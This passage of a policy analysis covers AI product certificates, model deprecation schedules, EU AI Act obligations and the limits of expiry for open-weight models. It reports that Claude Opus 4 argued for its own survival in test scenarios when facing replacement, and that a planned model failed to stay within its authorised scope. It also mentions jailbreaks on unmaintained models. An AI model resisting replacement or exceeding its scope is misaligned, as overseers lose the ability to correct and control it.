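| EU Code | The company | The company, on "reasonable grounds" | A deliberate change waits for the updated report. Otherwise the model stays on sale |
| Live certification (Brundage and colleagues) | The company, with monitoring by auditors | The auditor, using criteria in the certificate | Flagged or downgraded until reviewed |
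| Living certificate (ETSI) | The provider's automated measurements | The certifier's software, using agreed thresholds | Follows the latest results |
| Stated expiry conditions (Zietsman) | A person named in the document | Whoever relies on the document has to show that it still applies | Invalid until shown otherwise |

The designs differ most in the last column. The Code's approach suits a regulator who does not want to pull products off the market over every doubt. Zietsman's is the safest for people relying on the certificate, but it would leave a frequently updated product uncertified much of the time.

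A certificate for the product in the OpenAI example could combine parts of each. The numbers here are illustrative:

1. The certificate ends after twelve months at the latest.
2. The maker reports planned changes to the model, filters or user access before customers get them, and unplanned changes or incidents within five days. Safety fixes can go live immediately.
3. The certifier spends up to two weeks running a fixed set of short tests. During that time, a public register lists the certificate as "under review" and gives the reason.
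4. A failed test or a five-point rise in capability starts a full review, which may take three months. If the certifier hasn't finished by then, the certificate ends.

### Objections to the combined rule

This rule would have put the example product under review for at least 210 of the 392 days, enough that a buyer would reasonably question the certificate's value. The short tests for GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 account for six weeks of that time. The full review that began on 5 February 2026 would still have been running when the next one fell due on 23 April, so the product would have been under review continuously until late July.

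The main way to reduce that time is to start earlier. If the certifier gets access several weeks before release, part of the review overlaps with the developer's own testing. But a company that builds a product on OpenAI's model may not get the new version any sooner than its customers do, so this works best when the model's developer holds the certificate. Reusing earlier results would also help, if the certifier can tell which still apply.

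Automation could make the overload worse. If a living certificate checks 20 metrics every day, and each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, it will produce about seven false alarms a year. If each one revoked the certificate, customers would soon start ignoring revocations. Requiring a second failure on fresh data would prevent nearly all of these false revocations, provided the errors are independent. Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against overreacting to changes.

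Brundage and colleagues accept that, unlike in financial auditing, there is no consensus on what size of change should trigger recertification. A numerical threshold gives both sides a clear rule, but the Astra example shows how little it can take to change the result. Relying on judgment avoids that problem but lets a company shop for the most lenient auditor. The aviation approach seems the best available compromise, because it puts the burden of proof on the company and is based on the effect of a change instead of its size. It would still lead to disputes, and each one would take time while the product was under review.

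Most of these triggers rely on the company to report the change. In the scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues, even a second-level audit can miss long-running concealment and problems in systems the auditors didn't sample. They expect auditors to catch most changes that invalidate earlier findings only at the third level, and in January 2026 they judged that level not yet feasible. An automatic downgrade that depends on outsiders detecting the change is therefore not yet practical. Until it is, the fixed date limits how long an unreported change can go unnoticed, to twelve months in the example.

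ETSI's automated evidence only partly answers this objection. Reading logs with software removes the risk that someone forgets to report a change, and ETSI makes the provider liable for the integrity of the evidence. However, the provider also defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and runs the measuring equipment. A company could meet every threshold and still have a problem in something it didn't measure. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* notes that each system has named people responsible for its risks, which at least makes it clear who is accountable if something goes wrong.

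Letting software change a certificate's status automatically reduces legal certainty. A hospital that may use only certified software can plan around an expiry date printed on the certificate, but not around a status that could change overnight. Automatic revocation would also fit badly with Article 44 of the AI Act, which gives the provider time to fix the problem and a right of appeal. For certificates under the Act, it would be better to use the automated results to alert the notified body and leave the decision to people. Contracts could treat "under review" as valid for existing customers but not for new ones, so that a dispute over a threshold wouldn't shut down a working system.

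**Auditor dependence.** Under a three-year cycle, a certifier has few occasions to displease its client. Under the combined rule, it would have had to judge at least eight changes in 13 months, risking the client's fees each time. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment must not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough because an auditor may still worry about losing future work or access. In other fields, rules treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, because there are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor might exceed that share with its first client.

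Frequent reviews keep a certificate current, but they also increase each client's share of the auditor's income, which makes the auditor more dependent on that client. Fixed criteria for materiality would leave less room for favours, and an oversight body could check a sample of the "not material" decisions. Brundage and colleagues prefer to end the financial link between auditor and client, and wanted to see progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026.

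## Certified older models after a deprecation notice

The triggers discussed so far all respond to change. After a deprecation notice, a certified model normally stays the same until its provider switches it off, so version and capability triggers don't fire. The certificate can therefore end before or after the service does. How much this matters depends partly on what the provider still does for the model in its last months.

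### What "deprecated" means in practice

Among the models that other companies sell through Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, a "legacy" model is due for withdrawal, but customers can still set up new deployments of it for at least 30 days. A "deprecated" model accepts no new deployments, though existing ones normally run for at least another 90 days. Model providers can shorten this schedule. Microsoft's table listed four of xAI's Grok models as going from legacy to retired in 36 days, between 26 March and 1 May 2026.

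In early 2026, Anthropic closed deprecated models to new customers and warned that they were "likely to be less reliable than active models". By November, it had dropped both the restriction and the warning, and described a deprecated model only as functional but no longer recommended. One model it deprecated on 9 June still had no retirement date five months later.

A reseller may deprecate a model that its developer still lists as active. *Scheduled for Retirement*, by the German IT company T-Systems, gives 30 November 2026 as the end date for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic will keep available until at least July 2027. T-Systems has already removed the model from its price plans. GitHub (2026) gave a month's notice that its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, would drop Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on 1 September, although Anthropic had not issued a retirement notice for either. GitHub let individual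 subscribers on annual plans keep Claude Sonnet 4.6, another model in the same batch.

A model may remain available after it is retired. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company formally retired that model (listed as Claude 3 Opus in the earlier table) in January 2026 but still offers it to everyone who pays for the Claude app, and to developers on request. Anthropic makes no such promise for its other models. OpenAI offers more limited access, described in *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, which lets large customers switch on selected older models for a transition period.

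### GPT-4o and GPT-5.5

OpenAI is withdrawing GPT-4o in stages. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI. It was due to remove chatgpt-4o-latest, a text-only chat version, from the API three days later, after about three months' notice (VentureBeat, 2025). The dated API versions remain available until January 2027.

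OpenAI says in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that existing conversations default to newer models and that custom GPTs (assistants that customers configure themselves) move automatically to the closest equivalent. A company with a certificate for a custom GPT built on GPT-4o would have kept an assistant with the same name and instructions, but running on a model its assessor had never tested.

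GPT-5.5 shows a cleaner split between the app and the API. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* gave 14 October 2026 as the date when the model would leave ChatGPT, its workplace version and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. API customers could keep using it. At the start of December the API version still had no shutdown date, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for system administrators. In Codex, programmers who sign in with a subscription lose GPT-5.5, while those who use an API key keep it. A certificate for "Codex with GPT-5.5" could therefore still apply to one programmer's setup when a colleague no longer has access to the certified combination.

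OpenAI does not always retire a model from the API last. The Decoder (2026) reported that o3 would leave ChatGPT in August 2026 but stay in the API, whereas GPT-4.5 had left the API long before it left ChatGPT in June.

### When the certificate and the service come apart

| Situation | What the certificate still shows | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate outlives the service | A version that customers can no longer call met the requirements on the assessment date | The product's maker tells the assessor and stops advertising the certificate. The assessor withdraws it or moves it to an assessed replacement |
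| The service outlives the certificate | The same past result, with nobody vouching for it now | The maker renews or tells customers that it won't. Customers check whether their own rules require a valid certificate |
| Both continue while maintenance declines | The model passed the tests and resisted the attacks that assessors knew at the time | The provider or cloud host states what it still maintains. The assessor repeats the attack tests |

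The model's provider is missing from the first row because it usually doesn't know which of its customers' products hold certificates. OpenAI emails the developers who use a model before shutting it down, but it has no reason to write to their assessors. The shutdown is easy to notice, though, because a request that names GPT-5 will return an error after 11 December 2026.

From 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This is harder to notice because the customer's code keeps working, even though its answers, speed and cost change. If a company holds a certificate for a product on Gemini 2.5 Pro and nobody there reads the notice, then on 2 December the certificate is still valid and the product still works, but it runs on an untested model. Automatic rerouting is better than an outage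 for an ordinary chatbot, but an error message would be better for a certified product because it forces someone to act.

A certificate that outlives its model can still be useful in a dispute. If somebody refused a loan in 2026 challenges the decision in 2028, a record of what an assessor tested could help settle it, though it would help more if the same case could be put to the same model again. As Ku and Siddiqui point out, Article 18 of the AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems keep specified documents for ten years, and Article 19 makes them keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but neither article requires them to keep the model usable. The documents may therefore last about seven times as long as the typical model.

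### What providers still maintain

A certificate on a deprecated model is worth much more if the provider still blocks new jailbreaks and watches for misuse. Providers' commitments to do this are limited. Microsoft keeps the weights of generally available models in Foundry unchanged and may patch security holes in the software that runs them, without affecting the outputs. These patches protect the server but don't stop prompts that get past the model's refusals.

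Anthropic says that models no longer receive updates once they reach legacy status, the stage before deprecation. It doesn't specify whether this includes the filters around a model, which a company could well share between old and new models. OpenAI's deprecation terms promise notice and help with migration. Neither company's terms commit it to updating safety filters, monitoring misuse or repeating safety tests on a deprecated model. Both may do these things in practice, since a jailbreak on an old model can embarrass them as much as one on a new model. An assessor can't assume so without asking, and the certificate should include the answer.

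In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights of all models that are publicly released or in significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. It also commits to writing a report on each model when it deprecates it. Anthropic could use the preserved weights to rerun an old test if a court or an assessor asked, but the commitment doesn't entitle outsiders to a rerun.

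The same document describes an odder risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and behaved in misaligned ways when it had no other option. An AI agent that reads company email could come across its own deprecation notice. Nobody has reported such a case outside tests, but an assessor could easily add such a scenario to an agent's assessment.

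### What the AI Act says, and what remains untested

Because the Act's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, no authority or court has yet had to decide what happens to a certified system when its underlying model is retired.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The provider is the company behind the product, so the maker of a recruitment tool must keep monitoring it even if OpenAI has stopped maintaining the model inside. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must also monitor it, and must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

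A deprecation notice alone gives a notified body no ground to suspend or withdraw a certificate under Article 44, which applies when a system no longer meets the requirements. Article 17 provides a better basis for raising the issue, because it requires the provider's quality management system to include "security-of-supply related measures". An auditor could reasonably ask what the provider will do when its model supplier gives 60 days' notice, and treat the lack of an answer as a nonconformity.

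Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. According to Recital 177, "significant change" here means in substance the same as a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change significantly.

For a product built on a hosted model, this exemption may last little longer than the model. Suppose the recruitment tool in the earlier example, which a vendor launches in November 2027, runs on a brand-new model. If that model lasts the typical 16 months, the vendor has to replace it by March 2029, and the replacement probably counts as a significant change. The start of the Act's high-risk duties for a European recruitment tool would then depend on an American company's model retirement schedule.

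A separate paragraph of Article 111 gives providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both qualify, and OpenAI plans to shut down their last API versions more than six months before the deadline. Claude Opus 3 is older, from early 2024, and Anthropic will have to meet the Act's duties for it if the company keeps offering it to subscribers.

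Article 44 doesn't specify whether customers may keep using a system after its certificate expires, and nobody has tested the question. Under EU product law, physical goods generally have to comply when they go on the market, so a machine sold in the last week of a certificate doesn't become illegal a week later. A hosted AI system depends on its maker's servers every day, so a regulator might treat it as being supplied continuously.

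When Google reroutes Gemini requests from a high-risk product, a court would probably hold the product's maker responsible, since the maker chose the supplier and received the notice. Read literally, however, Article 25 could make Google the provider of every such product, because it gives that role to whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system.

GPT-4o might not count as withdrawn. OpenAI says the models behind ChatGPT's voice and image features are different from GPT-4o but use a "similar" base model. If those models share GPT-4o's pre-training run, they would count as the same general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines on model lifecycles, and the 2027 deadline would still matter.

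### A product whose model is retired

Suppose a company sells call centres a tool that infers from callers' voices whether they are angry. The Act treats the tool as a biometric system, and the company has a four-year certificate for it from a notified body. The tool runs on OpenAI's gpt-audio model. The real model dates from August 2025, and OpenAI gave notice on 20 July 2026 that it will shut the model down on 20 January 2027, recommending gpt-audio-1.5 as the replacement. Suppose also that these dates all fall two years later, so that the high-risk rules apply.

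The maker has 184 days. It might need six weeks to test the replacement, two to update its documentation, 13 for the assessment (the three months assumed earlier) and two to move its customers over. That comes to 23 weeks, or 161 days, which leaves 23 days. All four figures are guesses, and nobody yet knows how long an assessment under Annex VII will really take.

Other withdrawals would have given the maker far less time. It would miss the shutdown by 69 days with the 92 days' notice that OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1, and by 100 days with the 61 days that Anthropic gave for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have noticed the shorter notice, and one thread on OpenAI's developer forum is titled "January 14, 2027 - Shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, mini - without required notice".

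The maker needs the full 13 weeks if the swap is a substantial modification. It probably is, unless the maker described such a swap in advance, because the original assessment covered gpt-audio and a new model will almost certainly change how often the tool mistakes a loud caller for an angry one. The reanalysis by Ku and Siddiqui supports this, since a host's recommended replacement reversed 38% of decisions. Across three repetitions with the same model and case, the decision varied in only 2 of 100 such pairs, so chance alone can't account for a reversal rate that high, though the different settings might account for part of it.

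If the notified body accepted a supplement and needed only four weeks, the whole changeover would still take 98 days, six days more than the notice customers got for GPT-4.1.

The replacement may not accept the certified settings. GPT-5 had a "minimal" reasoning effort level, but the lowest level on its replacement, GPT-6.2 Sol, is "low", according to TecAdmin. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, from the latest version of its API. An assessor who tested an older Claude model at temperature zero to make results easier to repeat can't use that setting with its successor. OpenAI is also closing its Evals tool, which customers used to compare models, on 30 November 2026, 11 days before GPT-5 shuts down.

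When the notice period ends, the maker of the call-centre tool has three poor choices. It can switch the tool off, run an unassessed model under a certificate that no longer describes the product, or find another host that still offers the old model. The last is often the least bad, but the certificate would have to name the new host, and someone would have to check that the host serves the same model with equivalent filters.

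### Remedies

A customer can avoid silent upgrades by pinning a dated snapshot instead of using an alias. The pin lasts only until OpenAI shuts down that snapshot, and fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day as their base model. If OpenAI will sell the maker of a high-risk product dedicated capacity after that date, the two should agree on the terms, including who maintains the safety filters, before the assessor issues the certificate.

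**Longer notice.** Six months' notice is just enough in the call-centre example. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The article doesn't mention notice of retirement, but the agreement is an obvious place for it. A large bank could probably negotiate nine months, while a start-up buying on standard terms gets the published notice period.

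A certifier can also get shutdown dates directly from the provider. OpenAI's API returns an optional shutdown date for each model, so software could check it daily and open a review when a date appears.

**Pre-assessed substitutes.** The maker could have a second model assessed before it needs one. Anthropic lists a retirement date no earlier than a year after release, so a maker that needs 161 days would have to start on the substitute about 204 days after the first model's release. If the first assessment had taken three months, the maker would have held that certificate for less than four months before starting again.

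For Claude Sonnet 4.5, day 204 was 21 April 2026. The current Sonnet was then 4.6, which Anthropic may retire as early as 17 February 2027. The maker would have an approved substitute guaranteed to last only 79 days after Sonnet 4.5's retirement. When Anthropic gave notice in September, it recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead.

Providers change their recommended replacements too often for a certificate to rely on them. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. By 1 December it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol instead, and neither model existed when OpenAI gave notice of GPT-5's deprecation in June. OpenAI names no replacement for a preview model specialised in cybersecurity and points customers to "the most capable cyber model available to you". A certification scheme would do better to approve a fixed set of tests in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices,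 and let the maker choose any successor that passes.

**Transitional validity.** Under Article 36 of the Act, certificates can remain valid for nine months after a notified body loses its designation, provided that the national authority confirms there is no risk and another notified body takes responsibility and finishes its own assessment within 12 months. A scheme could similarly give a replacement model provisional status after a short set of tests when the certified model is withdrawn. The analogy is imperfect because a product covered by Article 36 is still the one that the original body tested, while the replacement model would have passed only the short tests.

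### Early expiry or extension

A scheme must also decide what happens if a certificate expires or comes up for review a few months before the model is shut down. It could let the certificate lapse to push users onto a newer model, or extend it to the shutdown date.

GPT-4o is the best argument for letting an older model's certificate lapse. By August 2025 OpenAI had admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog. OpenAI added guardrails to GPT-5.2 to detect possible health concerns and to discourage the kind of attachment some users had formed to GPT-4o (Fortune, 2026). Under a version rule, a certificate issued for GPT-4o in 2024 would have stayed in force throughout, because the snapshot had not changed. OpenAI keeps adding such protections. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for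 GPT-5.6* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Sol, which replaces GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT on 23 December, better protects teenagers in conversations about emotional reliance, disordered eating and dangerous activities.

Attackers have also had longer to study old models. A jailbreak found in month 14 works on a model assessed in month one, and it keeps working if the provider has stopped updating the filters.

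The case for an extension is that a fixed model's users have already found many of its failures and designed their checks around them, and a forced move would replace those failures with unknown ones. A sudden move also hurts some of the users the new safeguards are meant to protect. Willison relayed the argument that someone who already relies on a model for life advice could experience its unannounced removal as a painful loss.

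The newer model isn't always safer, either. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier. It may have raised its standards in between, so the episode doesn't prove that GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored worse than GPT-6 Astra on the same tests, but it does show that a developer's next version can fail a very important check for AI agents. OpenAI caught the problem before release, but a scheme that pushed customers onto each successor immediately would depend on developers always doing so.

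If a year of misplaced reliance costs $10 million, as estimated earlier, extending a certificate through Anthropic's 61-day notice period puts at most $1.7 million at risk. A full assessment costs about $1 million, so it would pay only if the old certificate were more than 60% likely to be wrong. It would also take three months, finishing after the shutdown. With six months' notice, the amount at risk is $5 million and the break-even probability falls to 20%, so longer notice strengthens the case for reassessment.

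For most deprecated models, a short recheck makes more sense. The weights haven't changed, so the assessor can keep the old accuracy results and repeat only the attack tests, using current methods. If 300 new attacks all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. An attacker who adapts to each refusal will do better, so passing the recheck is a minimum standard and doesn't prove that the model is safe.

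Extending the certificate to the shutdown date seems the better default for existing users, if the model passes the recheck and the provider confirms that it still maintains the filters. The extension should not cover new customers, even if the provider still accepts them. If the provider or an assessor has documented a serious weakness that the successor fixes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the certificate should end early by default. A certificate for a companion app built on GPT-4o should have ended early, with enough notice for users to adjust.

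A maker that expects a certificate extension has less reason to prepare a replacement, and may reach the shutdown date without one that has been assessed. A scheme can reduce that risk by granting extensions only to makers that have already booked the next assessment.

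## Why certificate expiry cannot retire open-weight models

The call-centre company in the previous section had 184 days to find a new model because OpenAI was shutting down the old one. If it had built its tool on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it could have kept the certified version for as long as it liked. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists a base that "providers can't change or deprecate" among the benefits of open weights.

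For the same reason, an expiry date does little to end the use of such a model. An expired certificate normally ends use in one of three ways, and publishing the weights weakens each to a different degree.

| How expiry ends use | Hosted model | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stops serving it | Everyone loses access at once | Only the provider's own service ends |
| The law bars further sale | New sales stop, and a regulator can order the provider to shut the service | New products that need a certificate can't use it lawfully, but existing copies still run |
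| Buyers refuse it | Sales fall | Sales fall among buyers who ask for a certificate |

@IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese summary of a Mozilla report on open models, gives examples of a hosted model being withdrawn and of open weights staying in use. On 12 June 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including companies that had no warning. After at least eight jurisdictions restricted hosted AI services, companies banned the services but kept running the weights on their own machines.

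### Downloads after support ends

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In May 2026, the most downloaded model with seven to nine billion parameters was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024, with 152.4 million downloads. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, still ranked ninth with 31.2 million.

Those are lifetime totals, which favour old models, so growth is better evidence. Downloads of all Llama models rose from 323.7 million at the start of September 2025 to 476 million six months later, an increase of about 25 million a month, although Meta released few new models in that time. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* notes that Meta no longer updates or supports the Llama models.

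Llama's use through hosting companies fell while people kept downloading the model files. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, Llama's share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Here "zero" means that no Llama model was among the month's ten busiest open models, the only ones for which Lambert and Brand had data.

Groq, the hosting company whose recommended replacement reversed 38% of decisions in the earlier comparison, has also told users to move from Llama 3.1 8B to a small OpenAI model. Ku and Siddiqui point out that a host can shut down a model without anyone destroying its weights. The old model was lenient, approving 49 of their 50 test cases, but a company running its own copy can keep using it indefinitely.

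Download counts are a rough measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so an automated pipeline can add thousands of downloads, while a company that serves millions of people may download a model once. Published totals also differ. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months, while theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* gives about 2 billion in seven. The upward trend is more reliable than any of the totals.

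Most of the evidence also concerns small models. According to theCUBE Research, models with more than 70 billion parameters made up only 3% of download volume in 2026. No model published that year reached the top 25. One leading entry, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, years after its release. That model converts text into numbers for search software and has none of the abilities that worry frontier model assessors. The evidence that old open models stay in use is therefore strong for small models and weaker for the largest, though a few determined users are enough to cause harm with a dangerous model.

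### Copies that the developer doesn't control

Deleting the original files would leave the copies in place. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more appearing every day. Many are fine-tuned, meaning somebody has trained them further for a particular purpose, and some are derived from other derived models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from an original.

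Compressed versions of a model, which run on ordinary computers, can be more popular than the original. *Darwin Family* (2026), a paper on models made by merging others, reports that by 22 April 2026 people had downloaded the official files of its models about 33,000 times and copies by other uploaders, most of them compressed, about 63,600 times. Nearly two-thirds of the downloads were therefore of files the developers couldn't delete, even if they withdrew their own.

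Updates cannot retire an open-weight model either. A provider that blocks a new jailbreak on a hosted model protects every user the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch, and someone who wants the jailbreak to work will keep the old one.

### Published weights under EU law

The AI Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as one way of doing this. A model is placed on the market only once, and the expiry of a certificate could not reverse that. The Act also does not provide for certificates for general-purpose models, so it has to rely on the developer's duties.

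Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the weights are public, the provider can delete its own upload and ask other sites to delete their copies. The Act's duties for distributors concern AI systems, so they don't seem to apply to a site that only hosts a copy of the model's files. Nobody has yet tested how far a recall would reach.

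Open-source developers have lighter duties. Under Article 53, a provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to draw up technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, licences that forbid commercial use or add conditions above a certain number of users don't qualify for this exemption. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 31B and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as open weights with restricted use, so they may not qualify either, depending on the restriction.

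The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, as the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) repeats. That limit may apply to fewer open models than it seems to. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b range from 4.2 to 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about half the Act's threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index, with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute. The Commission could individually designate such a model as posing systemic risk. Chinese developers have since released much larger models that may well exceed the threshold, but there seem to be no public estimates of their training compute.

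If an open model does pose systemic risk, its developer can update the risk report that the Code requires, but the update doesn't change the copies people have downloaded. The duty to protect the weights from theft also ends once the developer makes them public.

Usually no one is assigned responsibility for a modified copy. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so under the one-third test, someone who modified it would become a provider only by using more than 1.3 × 10^24. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the six-operations rule, fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^20 operations, roughly one six-thousandth of that threshold. Almost none of the derivatives on Hugging Face can have come near the threshold, so their uploaders are not legally providers of a new model.

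The law has much more control over products built on open-weight models than over the weights themselves. Anyone who sells a high-risk system built on a downloaded model is the provider of that system, must have it assessed once the duties apply, and can't rely on the open-source exemption. If the system needed a certificate, the provider would have to stop selling it when the certificate expired. But the Act places no duties on someone who runs the same weights at home for personal use.

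### What an expiry date can still end

Expiry most easily ends the developer's own claim that the model is certified. Once the certificate lapses, the developer has to stop making that claim, and a model page that still displays the certification mark is wrong.

Hosts can also act on an expiry date, and many people use open models only through a host. According to @IT, open-weight models accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's traffic by mid-2026, and the five models with the most traffic that June were all open. A host that closed its endpoint for an expired model, or labelled the model "certificate expired" in its catalogue, would affect many ordinary users. Some would go to a host in another country, but most people building a customer-service bot would probably choose a newer model from the same host.

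Public buyers can require a current certificate in their tenders, and an insurer could exclude losses from a product whose model no longer has one. Larger companies may care most about certificates. In the survey behind Mozilla's report, 73% of large-company teams using closed models had put a product into service, compared with 57% of those using open ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to operating tools and trust. A certificate might increase trust, in which case losing it would hurt, but the survey didn't cover certificates.

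All of these work only on people who have a reason to comply, and a criminal who already has the weights loses nothing when the certificate expires.

### How far open models trail

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by a few months in ability. That lag determines how soon a capability that assessors first see in a hosted model, which its provider can withdraw, appears in an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. The October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject.

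| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, through most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is probably at the low end. It corresponds to a gap of eight points on the capability index, which would take nearly seven months to close at the 14 points a year that Epoch gives elsewhere. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The first closed model in Epoch's table to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post comparing public with private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the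 gap by almost half, though by its own account the data are imperfect.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer such simulations than short tasks.

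Neither result shows that open models will soon match the newest closed ones. The comparison models predate the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI declines to predict whether open models will make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models.

### Does an old open model add any risk?

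One reply is that expiry doesn't matter much here, because an old open model stops adding risk once a stronger one is out. An attacker will pick the best tool available, so taking away the second best changes little. The Code uses similar reasoning in its security rules, which don't require a company to protect a model from theft if anybody can already download a more capable one.

The leading open models do change quickly enough to support this. Around the time GLM-5.2 came out in June, AISI and CAISI both rated it the strongest open model for hacking. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, released soon afterwards, beat it in a joint test by the two institutes. By October, GLM-5.3 led Epoch AI's hacking index. By the autumn, an attacker with enough money and hardware would have had little reason to use GLM-5.2.

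Some attackers will prefer a weaker model because it is cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed worse. Someone sending out thousands of attacks might well choose DeepSeek. Many people also can't run a trillion-parameter model, but an old eight-billion-parameter model fits on a laptop.

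"Stronger" also has to mean stronger at the dangerous task in question. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. A newer model that writes better exploits might know less about pathogens than an older one, especially if its developer removed material about them from the training data.

A serious weakness is that the argument never applies to the strongest open model at any given time. When used to justify a release, it also puts the blame on the first developer to publish a dangerous model and lets everyone who later publishes a comparable one say that they added nothing. The total risk may still rise, because each new model comes with its own fine-tunes, cheaper versions and users.

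An old model also doesn't necessarily become less dangerous as defenders prepare. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who has the weights can try the same on next year's fixes, unless browser makers start shipping fixes as soon as they publish them.

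Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

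The marginal-risk argument also covers only misuse. If a lender uses a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to decide applications, the existence of better models doesn't help the applicants the lender wrongly refuses. Most certificates for AI products concern errors of this kind. The risk of such errors doesn't fall as a model ages, and it rises if the world has changed since the model was trained.

On balance, the argument is a good enough reason for regulators not to try to track down copies of old weights online. It doesn't justify using an uncertified old model in a product, and it is a poor reason to publish a new one.

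### One assessment for the model's whole life

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights after release, so the most important assessment comes before it, and its conclusion has to hold for as long as people use the model. Llama 2 7B was still among the most downloaded models of its size almost three years after release, so five years is a reasonable planning period.

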